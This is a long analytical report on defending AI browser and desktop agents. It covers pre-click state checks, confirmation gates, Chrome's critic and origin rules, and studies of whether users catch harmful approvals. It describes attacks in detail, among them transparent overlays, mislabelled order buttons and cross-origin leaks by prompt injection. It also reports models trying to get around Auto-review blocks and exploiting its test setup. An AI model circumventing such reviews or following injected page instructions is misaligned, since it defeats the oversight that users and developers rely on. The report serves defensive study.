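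A check inside the browser can run closer to the click. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, includes code for such a check for its browsing agent. The browser stores the page content from the agent's last observation and can compare it with the live page just before an action. If the comparison fails, the browser logs "TOCTOU Check Failed" and doesn't carry out the action. According to a comment in the code, the check is synchronous, so the browser starts the action immediately afterwards, before its state can change. The code contains no figures on how many attacks the check stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

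Jiang and colleagues would like browsers to offer something similar to every agent. A program would send a click together with a condition, such as the target's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. They also suggest briefly freezing only the area around the target.

### Comparing screenshots before the click

A DOM monitor can't detect a window that another program opens over the browser. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* deals with this case. It assumes that malicious software is already running on the user's desktop, with the same rights as any ordinary program. Its defence, Pre-execution UI State Verification, takes a new screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if any of three comparisons fails:

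- **The area around the click.** The program cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point from the old and new screenshots. It computes their structural similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. The limit is 0.92.
- **The rest of the screen.** The program counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit is 0.2% of them.
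- **The list of open windows.** The program looks for new windows with words such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in their titles.

All this takes less than 0.1 seconds. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from 45 trials of each attack with the defence off and 45 with it on.

| What appears after the screenshot | Clicks redirected without the defence | Clicks stopped by the defence |
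|---|---|---|
| A banner in the corner of the screen | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A warning dialog in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A window that fills the screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A window over the "Place Order" button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A transparent element over the whole web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The defence reduced redirected clicks from 75 in 180 trials to none. That is a better summary than the study's headline result, that the defence stopped all 180 trials in the first four rows, because half of those trials used a banner or dialog that had never redirected a click even without the defence. The corner banner didn't cover anything the agent wanted, so the agent's click would have reached the right target.

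Each screen comparison catches changes that the other misses. The window over the button changed only the area around the click, which the second comparison leaves out, while the corner banner changed only the rest of the screen. The list of windows caught nothing that the two comparisons missed, and malicious software could avoid detection by that list by choosing a different window title.

The limit of 0.92 also leaves a smaller margin than the study suggests. Harmless changes scored above 0.97, and the window over the button scored 0.54 on average. But across all the models and tasks, that attack scored as high as 0.89, even though the window was red and the button was blue. A window that looked more like the button might score above the limit.

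The transparent element left the screen looking the same. It intercepted the click and sent the order form to the attacker's address, while the agent reported that it had pressed "Place Order". The defence stopped the attack in one of these 45 trials, and only because an unrelated browser animation had changed 0.4% of the pixels.

### Were there really no false alarms?

The study reports zero false alarms in 30 trials with no attacker, but 30 trials are too few to establish that the rate is low. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no alarms in 30 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of almost one in ten. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, makes the same point about his own work, where zero errors in 32 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 9%. Showing that the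 rate is below 1% by this method would take about 300 trials without an alarm.

The study also had 3 false alarms in 135 trials, all caused by browser animation, not the attack. One was the stopped trial with the transparent element, and the other two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, each had one in 45 trials. That is a rate of about 2.2% on a simple checkout page. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a 20-click task has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm.

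The defence would probably cancel more clicks unnecessarily on busier pages. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the limit of 0.2% of the area outside the square is 4,096 pixels, a patch 64 by 64. A common advertisement format, 300 by 250, has 75,000 pixels. If the picture in it changes between the screenshot and the click, the defence will cancel the click even if the advertisement is nowhere near the button. The researcher set the limit on a quiet Ubuntu desktop, where a blinking cursor and a clock changed less than 0.05% of the pixels per second, and advises setting it again for other systems.

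Pixel checks can raise many false alarms outside a quiet desktop. Abrich tested a different check on automated data entry over a remote connection to a Windows server, where the picture arrives as compressed video. In 105 runs, no data went into the wrong record, but the check wrongly stopped 40 runs, including 12 of 20 fault-free runs in a medical-records program. The causes included shifts of one or two pixels and text cursors that hadn't settled. Abrich runs a company that sells services based on this software, so he had little reason to exaggerate its false alarms.

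### What does each kind of monitoring miss?

The table compares how the two designs handle changes that could happen just before an agent presses "Place order". Researchers have tested only a few of these cases, so most entries are inferences from how the designs work.

| Change during the gap | Comparing screenshots | Watching the DOM |
|---|---|---|
| Another program's window covers the button | Detects it | Misses it |
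| The total rises from $40 to $90 | Probably misses it unless the total is close to the button | Detects it |
| A transparent element covers the button | Misses it | Uncertain |
| The form's destination changes | Misses it | Detects it only if it watches that attribute |
| A script gives the button a new function | Misses it | Misses it |
| The price changes on the server but not on the page | Misses it | Misses it |
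| An advertisement from another site changes its picture | False alarm | Ignores it |

Changing one digit of the price alters at most a few hundred pixels, well under the 4,096-pixel limit, so a defence based on screenshots could let the agent pay $90. A DOM monitor records the new text immediately.

It is harder to tell whether the defence would detect the transparent element. In the desktop study, that element was already in the page but hidden, and a change to its display style made it active. The attributes that Jiang and colleagues name don't include style or `action`, which holds a form's destination. Their ResizeObserver might still detect the element, because the program starts observing elements as they become visible. A newly added element would be easier to detect.

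Monitoring both the DOM and the screen would cover more of the cases in the table, but nobody appears to have tested the two together against pages that change during the gap. The desktop study leaves a DOM check to future work. Abrich's system combines screen checks with DOM checks, including one for elements that cover the click target, but he tested it mainly on whether agents finished office tasks correctly, not against changes timed to fall between the screenshot and the click. If either check can cancel a click, the combination will have at least as many false alarms as the worse check alone.

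What a DOM check misses also depends on what it compares. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that takes a simple fingerprint of the page before and after each action, to tell the model whether the action had any effect. The fingerprint contains the address, the title, the number of elements, the length of the text, the scroll position and the selected element. Unlike a comparison of pixels, it isn't affected by a ticking clock or a moving carousel. But the first version missed changes inside frames and text replaced by other text of the same length. As a security check, it would therefore miss a total that rises from $40 to $90. Han added fingerprints for frames and, for some actions, a hash of the text, which is a short code that changes whenever the text does.

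### Blocking only the changes that matter

Both defences treat almost any change as suspicious. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such rules and compared them with a rule that checks only the facts an action depends on. The experiments used database operations, such as granting someone an approved role, instead of web pages. Another program changed the data just before the agent's operation, and only some of the changes made the operation unsafe.

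| The program blocks the operation if | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe operations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0% |
| A required fact is no longer true | 0% | 0% |

The last rule worked only for the facts the researchers had listed. When they tested five dangers that weren't on the list, such as an expired approval, the program allowed the unsafe operation every time. The rule that blocks any change to the record caught three of the five.

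For the checkout page, a list of required facts might look like this:

```
press ref_7 only if:
  the total is at most $50
  the cart holds only the item the user asked for
  ref_7 is still the element at (912, 640)
  the form still goes to /orders
```

A moving advertisement wouldn't stop this click, but a higher total would. The list still has to include everything that matters, and an attacker can look for whatever it leaves out. It also relies on values from the page, so it can't catch a dishonest shop that displays $40 and charges $90.

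The program should itself keep track of what the agent observed. Zheng and colleagues tested a variant of the second rule in which the model supplied the record's version number. Some models often wrote the wrong number, and the wrong number sometimes happened to match the changed record. This variant allowed unsafe operations in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the program stored the number.

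### What should the agent do after a block?

An agent that learns only that something changed may try again. Zheng and colleagues examined blocked actions where every retry would have been unsafe. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when the program reported only that the version had changed and supplied data that could be out of date. They retried in 26.6% of cases when the data was current. The rate fell to 5.2% when the program also reported that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and the value it had found.

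If the page changes, the model can look again and choose again, but the page can also change during the second attempt. In Chen and Wang's tests, restarting the model worked in 99% of trials when the target balloon jumped once and then stayed still. When the balloon drifted at two pixels per second, the original click still hit it every time, but restarting took so long that every click after a restart missed.

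Their alternative keeps the chosen action and updates only its details. Just before the click, a small program finds the target in the newest screenshot and corrects the coordinates, which takes about a millisecond. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, this worked in every trial with the drifting balloon, and also when a banner moved a button or a login code changed. It worked in 99 of 100 trials when the agent had to follow one named balloon among several. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the updated click hit the drifting balloon in 69 of 100 trials, while the original click never did. Updating can't help when the right action changes, such as when a signal to buy becomes a signal to sell.

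Chen and Wang wrote a separate update for each task and didn't test these updates against an attacker. Updating a position is fairly safe if the program can confirm that the element is the same one. Automatically updating a price is unsafe, because the agent would accept the $90 total that the check was supposed to catch. If a value the user mentioned has changed on the page, the agent has to compare it with the user's limit again before clicking.

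## Which actions are held for the user's approval, and by what rule?

A program can compare a changed total with the user's limit only if the user gave one. If someone asks an agent to buy printer ink without mentioning a price, a person has to decide whether $90 is acceptable. A confirmation gate, which is a rule that holds an action until the user approves it, lets the user make that decision.

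### The parts of a gate

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives an example from Operator, an early browser agent. A user told Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator wrote the email and asked for approval before sending it, which gave the user a chance to read the text.

The trigger is the condition that makes the gate hold an action for the user's approval, in this case sending an email. Operator's gate was in the model, which determined when to stop. Developers can also put a gate in the browser, the operating system, or the program that carries out the agent's actions. A gate in the model can take the whole task into account, but it is unreliable when a page misleads the model. A browser can hold a request even if the model has been misled, but it has less information about what the user wants. An operating system can hold a software installation or a file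 deletion, but it can't distinguish a purchase on a web page from any other click.

If the model writes the approval question, it will repeat its own mistakes. For example, "I'm about to continue to the delivery options. Shall I proceed?" gives the user no hint of a purchase. A better question includes the amount, the recipient and the site.

Waiting for the user's approval lengthens the time between checking an action and carrying it out. A user may take several minutes to reply, so the approval gate should store the values the user approved and ask again if any of them changes before the click.

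### After a refusal

An agent whose action is refused can stop, find a safer way to do the task, or try to get the same thing done anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how two models responded to blocks by Auto-review, a second model that can block risky commands in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Each block comes with an instruction not to attempt anything similar. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a block or exploit the test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited a weakness in how the researchers had set up Auto-review.

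Both models persisted more when the obstacle was an ordinary restriction in the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The two tests used different tasks, but the results fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that agents retry less when the program explains what was wrong.

On a deceptive page, a second attempt at a refused action may look like a new action. Suppose the user refuses a $90 payment and the shop then puts the same purchase behind a button labelled "Confirm address". A gate that records only the refused button will allow this click. It also needs to record the recipient and amount of the refused payment.

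### What makes an action high-stakes?

OpenAI ranked Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. It ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical requests, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

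These mistakes show why a list of dangerous buttons is hard to write. The medication reminder cost nothing and wasn't sent to anyone else, but it could have done more harm than the food order. Removing labels doesn't delete any email, but the user may not remember which messages had them.

Users can often get money back, since a shop may refund shoes bought by mistake, but a bank transfer to a stranger is harder to recover. Disclosure is usually permanent because the recipient can keep a copy. A message can disclose information and also commit the user to something, such as a meeting or a price. Changed permissions can seem easy to undo because a user can stop sharing a folder in seconds, but until then other people can read or copy its contents without the agent doing anything more.

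The risk also depends on details that the button doesn't show. "Send" can deliver a note to a friend or a confidential price list to 500 customers. Liu and colleagues' image classifier blocked some harmless clicks for this reason.

### Fixed rules and the model's judgement

A fixed rule uses a condition that software can test without interpreting the page, such as whether a site is on a list. It gives the same result every time, and no text on a page can stop it from requiring approval. But a rule based on a list of banks requires approval even when the user only wants to check a balance, and it doesn't cover a fraudulent shop that opened yesterday.

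Operator relied mainly on judgement to decide which actions needed the user's approval. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes an extract from its instructions, which Johann Rehberger had obtained. They required the agent to ask before the "final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, but not before adding items to a cart or taking other "intermediate steps". This reduces the number of questions, but the agent has to recognise the final step, which is also the first step on a page with one-click ordering.

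OpenAI has since divided the policy into its own rules for high-risk actions and a second set that developers can adapt to their products, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The model learns to follow both sets and receives them as instructions, so OpenAI can change its rules quickly when it finds a problem. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI also describes controls for GPT-6 Astra that can restrict the sites and desktop programs an agent may use, limit uploads and downloads, and set when a person must confirm a consequential action. Deciding whether an action is consequential can still require judgement, unlike applying a fixed rule such as a list of approved sites.

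Developers could also derive the rule for when an agent asks for approval from users' past decisions. Yuhao Wu and colleagues, in work listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, studied what influences people when they give agents access to data, and built a model to predict their choices. Such a model could remove questions that users nearly always answer with yes, but it could also approve an attacker's request that resembles a routine one.

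### How often do OpenAI's agents ask when they should?

The usual measure is recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent requests it. Operator's recall figure comes from 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall for Operator's successor, and the GPT-5.5 card gives scores for similar tests without defining them.

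| Agent or model | Published | General | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the general score has hardly changed. The GPT-5.5 card also lists scores of 91% to 94% for three earlier models. OpenAI considers the ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

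If the general score of 94% is a recall rate and the misses are independent, an agent that takes ten actions requiring confirmation has a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of failing to ask at least once. Recall also doesn't measure how often the agent asks needlessly, and none of these results includes a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation on 92% of the actions that required it, so the reduction could only be that large if users stopped nearly every mistake it asked them about.

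The GPT-6 Astra card reports how often the agent caused an unintended outcome, rather than how often it asked for confirmation. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows each model's rate of unintended outcomes without and with the confirmation policy, which is on by default for users.

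| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-6 Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80%, but cut its data leaks and unauthorised messages by only 35–38%. It reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions somewhat but didn't reduce its data leaks. One likely reason is that a purchase usually ends with a recognisable step, while private data can leak through an ordinary form field.

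GPT-5.5's perfect score for payments doesn't contradict these results, which come from a different model and a different test. But the results suggest that a high score on ordinary tasks doesn't carry over to tasks designed to cause mistakes. The workplace tests don't show how well the policy works when a button is falsely labelled.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports attack success for its Chrome extension but gives no confirmation rules or recall figure. With Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time, which Anthropic called a meaningful risk. The extension's classifiers look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find an attack. The 1% figure covers only prompt injection, so users can't infer from it how often the agent would ask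 before placing an order.

### How Chrome combines its checks

Parker describes the design that Google's Chrome team had developed by December 2025 for its Gemini browsing agent. It combines fixed rules with several models, and asks the user in three situations:

- **Entering a sensitive site.** Chrome checks the address against a list that includes banking and medical sites, and asks before the agent goes there.
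- **Signing in with a saved password.** Chrome asks before Google Password Manager signs in. The model has no direct access to the saved passwords.
- **Taking a consequential action.** Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to do the next step.

The site check is a fixed rule, and a password sign-in is an equally definite event for the browser to act on. The third case depends on recognising what an action will do, and Parker promises only an attempt.

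Chrome also checks actions without asking the user. The planning model has to read web pages, so a page can mislead it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore reviews each step:

1. The planning model proposes an action.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action, but no unfiltered page content, and judges whether the action serves the user's goal.
3. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If not, the planning model gets feedback and has to revise its plan.
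4. After repeated rejections, the planning model can return control to the user.

The isolation keeps a page's content from reaching the critic directly. It also leaves the critic with less information about the page than the planning model has.

Other rules limit where the agent can read and act. They apply to origins, the units browsers use to separate sites. The full design has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients delivered, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from unlisted origins, such as advertisements.

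The functions that choose these origins don't receive untrusted page content, and the planning model can't add an origin without their approval. A variant of the critic checks each new origin before the agent goes there, including when a page redirects the browser. An address can also carry stolen data, for example when an agent adds a user's account number to the end of a link. Chrome therefore uses a fixed check to restrict addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

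A classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planning model is working. It stops actions that result from content it classifies as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the model. The user can follow a log of the agent's steps and can pause the agent, stop it or take over at any time.

Parker doesn't report how often these layers catch an attack or interrupt a legitimate task. The team tests them against automatically generated malicious sites, and Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach. Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the writable origins.

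### What seven browsers allowed

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined what agents could reach in products that people were already using. In January and February 2026, they tested Brave, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that prevents one site's code from reading another site's pages. An agent that can read everything on the screen isn't necessarily bound by it. In the researchers' test, the user asked for a summary of a hostile page that contained a frame from another site. An instruction on the page led the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker.

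The full attack worked in Atlas's Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for it, so it could work there if a prompt injection succeeded. The sensitive site must also allow other pages to display it in a frame and have permissive cookie settings, so many sites would not be exposed to this attack. A hostile advertisement might be able to do the reverse and get the agent to read the page around it.

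The study didn't test confirmation gates, but its attack shows how one could fail. The user asks for a summary, and the agent leaks information without ever pressing "Buy" or "Send", so a gate triggered only by those buttons would not ask for approval. To catch the leak, the gate would have to require approval before the agent types one site's information into another site's page.

Chrome's full system of origin sets would address this attack by hiding the frame from the model. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome met the conditions for the attack within about two months of Parker's description. This may be because the first version of the system was simpler and didn't track read-only origins separately.

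Stronger limits also made the agents less useful. Brave, Edge and Firefox had better security properties but fewer agentic features. According to the University of Washington, Firefox's AI mode was the least risky of the seven and also the most limited.

### How a purchase can get past the gate

Return to the checkout page, and suppose that the "Place order" button has the accessible name "Continue". The user has asked what delivery would cost. The agent reads the accessibility tree, finds `button "Continue" [ref_7]`, and proposes this step:

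```
action: click ref_7
label:  Continue
reason: go on to the delivery options
```

The gate holds purchases for the user's approval but lets intermediate steps through. It classifies this action from the agent's description as an intermediate step, so it doesn't hold it. The browser submits the form to /orders, and the shop charges the card it has on file.

The gate followed its rule correctly, but it had the wrong facts. Let *m* be the chance that the page makes the agent mistake a purchase for something harmless, and *r* the gate's recall when the agent understands what it is doing. If the agent never asks about an action it thinks is harmless, the gate will ask in only

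(1 − *m*) × *r*

of these cases. If an agent misread the order button as often as the open models did in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests with swapped labels, at least 93% of the time, a gate with perfect recall would ask in at most 7% of cases.

Chrome's other layers might not help either. The shop isn't a bank or a medical site, and the user sent the agent there, so it would probably be among the writable origins. The page contains no instruction for the injection classifier to detect. The critic would have to judge from the metadata. If the metadata describes a click on "Continue" to view delivery options, the action serves the user's goal. If it includes the form's address, the critic might detect the word "orders", but Parker doesn't specify which details the critic receives.

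### Facts that the page can't write

A gate can avoid the agent's misreading by checking what the action will do. The table compares possible sources of this information for the checkout button. The answers follow from how the page and the payment work, not from tests.

| What the gate reads | Who can falsify it | Would it ask about this order? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reason for the click | A page that misleads the agent | No |
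| The button's accessible name | Whoever controls the page's code | No |
| The address that will receive the form | The shop chooses the path, but can't disguise its own site from the browser | Only if the rule covers /orders |
| The payment request at the user's bank or wallet | The shop can request a payment, but can't make $90 appear as $40 | Yes |

If malicious code redirects the form to another site, the gate can still get the actual destination site from the browser, whatever the page displays. But the shop chooses the part of the address after the site name, so a dishonest shop could call its ordering page /delivery. The gate could instead hold every form submission, but searches and logins submit forms too, so users would have to answer many more approval requests.

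The amount and the recipient should come from the bank or wallet that will make the payment. Its question might look like this:

```
Pay $90.00 to Example Shop?
You asked the agent to: find out what delivery would cost
```

The first line comes from the payment request and the second from the user's words, so neither is text from the page. The gate requires approval even though the agent thinks it is pressing "Continue". This also exposes a shop that displays a total of $40 but charges $90, which can't be detected by comparing the page with itself.

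The same method works for some other actions. An email service can identify the real recipients of a message, and a file-storage service can identify who is about to gain access to a folder. A password manager can compare the site's actual address with the one the user saved the password for.

The user can be asked to approve a payment only if it passes through a system that waits for their answer. A shop that already has the user's card details can charge the card from its own server without sending a payment request through the browser, so the user would need a card or wallet that requires approval for each payment. The payment service also may not receive the contents of the cart, in which case it can't warn the user that the agent has ordered the wrong ink at the expected price.

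The approval request also needs protection. A web page can convincingly imitate a confirmation window, and malicious software on the computer can cover a real one. A message on the user's phone is harder for either to imitate, but no such protection helps if the user approves requests without reading them.

### Alternatives to asking

An undo period lets the action go ahead but delays its effect. An email service, for example, can wait before delivering a message so that the sender can cancel it. This suits mistakes like the eight that Operator's users could have reversed quickly. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and an agent that mistook an order button for "Continue" won't report the order, so a notice from the shop or bank would be more useful. An undo period can't help once private information has reached a hostile page.

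A spending limit works even if neither the agent nor the user notices the deception. If the agent pays with a card that has a $50 limit, the bank declines a $90 payment however it is described on the page or by the agent. The limit should apply to the whole task, because a dishonest shop could otherwise take two payments of $45. The limit won't stop an unwanted $40 purchase.

Drafting lets an agent do the work without committing the user to the result. The agent can write ten emails and leave them for the user to check together, which interrupts the user once instead of ten times. But the draft has to stay somewhere the user trusts. If the agent types it into a form on a hostile page, the page's code can read the text before anyone presses "Send", or submit the form itself, as in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack.

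Another model can sometimes review actions in the user's place. On a computer-use safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, adding Auto-review reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. Automated review doesn't interrupt anyone unless it stops legitimate work, but a reviewer that receives the agent's misreading as fact can make the same mistake.

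The agent can refuse the riskiest tasks. Operator didn't trade stocks at all, and in a test with generated requests it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse, such as banking transactions. The ChatGPT agent refused 89% of tasks such as account transfers.

Another rule lets the agent work only while the user is watching. In OpenAI's watch mode, Operator paused on sites such as email services if the user became inactive or left the page. The ChatGPT agent did the same when working in a logged-in email or bank account. This lets the user intervene without approving every step, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating the task.

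Handing over control requires the user's attention only at the end. In Parker's example, the agent finds a T-shirt and adds it to the cart, then shows a "Take over task" button so that the user can pay. The user sees "Place order" on the checkout button, so its false accessible name does not mislead them. If the visible label also reads "Continue", the user may press it too.

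## Do users catch the mistakes they are asked to approve?

A confirmation gate can pause a harmful action, but the action goes ahead unless the user refuses it. Browser makers have relied on users this way for much longer than agent developers have, and their security warnings work better than many researchers expected.

### What browser warnings achieve

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users dismissed each type of warning and continued to the site.

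| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site is a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users obeyed five of the six warnings. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) also found that Chrome users ignored only about a fifth of malware warnings. Participants in earlier laboratory studies ignored warnings much more often. In one of those studies, 55% to 100% of participants continued past identity warnings. The earlier studies used older designs, and when another group repeated that experiment, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies of people supervising agents may have the same bias.

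False alarms probably explain part of the difference between the warnings. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, but many identity warnings came from badly configured servers. Chrome users continued past the most common identity error 82% of the time, typically after about 1.7 seconds. They continued past the rarer expired-certificate error 57% of the time, typically after about 2.7 seconds. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The errors may also have appeared on different kinds of site.

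An agent's approval requests are more like the identity warnings, because most of them concern actions that are perfectly all right.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure shows whether users review requests carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are legitimate, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so could someone who refuses three at random.

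Measuring whether users pay attention to what they approve requires some requests that are known to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

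Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Human testers blocked only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised detection to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results when it made the automatic reviewer the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. In the company's earlier tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

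People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of these 7. The requests described each action in plain language, which probably helped, and the session was short.

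The 60% figure also depends on what counts as harmful. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post revealing that the user was travelling. If the airport call is excluded, the group's refusal rate is about 68%.

### Three reasons for a wrong approval

Users may approve a harmful action for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Some don't read the request. Some read it but lack the facts to judge it. Others have the facts but fall for the same trick as the agent.

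Some users stop reading the requests or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Attention can also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time, and the reviewers' comments suggested declining scrutiny more than well-founded trust.

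In 31 of the file-damage reports, the approval request didn't give users enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line. A web agent's request to "click Continue" has the same problem if the button places an order.

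Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much additional facts help in catching mistakes in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can't detect the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

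Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of request.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
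| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but it roughly doubled the time per decision and led people to refuse slightly more legitimate requests. The benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last format reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best format, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse in daily use, where far fewer than half of all requests are harmful.

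### When the page fools the user too

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the user and the agent face the same dark pattern. Twenty-two participants did 16 tasks, each on a website with one dark pattern. They did eight themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. Letting a recording run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection. About 11 people saw each pattern in each condition.

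Averaged across the patterns, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone, close to the human rate in DECEPTICON, and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. They did better when overseeing Operator on ten patterns and worse on two. On the other four, everyone avoided the trick in both conditions.

Much of the credit belongs to Operator. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person overseeing it, the avoidance rate averaged 98% on those 11 patterns but only 54% on the five where it had needed help:

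| Dark pattern | What the page does | Avoided alone | Avoided while overseeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Selects a harmful option in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | Uses confusing wording, such as double negatives | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | Gets users to share more personal data than necessary | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | Disguises details that matter to the decision | 20% | 33% |
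| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The drop on forced registration amounts to about one person, but the low rates in the last three rows show that asking users for approval has limits. Several participants thought that having to register was normal. A request to approve a new account wouldn't help them, because they already believe they have to register. They need a fact that contradicts the page, such as that the site also accepts comments from guests.

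Oversight also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. One participant said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Participants often avoided a trick only because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

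### Is it better to improve the gate or the user's answers?

Let *g* be the share of harmful actions that the gate holds for approval, and *u* the share of those that users refuse. Together they stop

*g* × *u*

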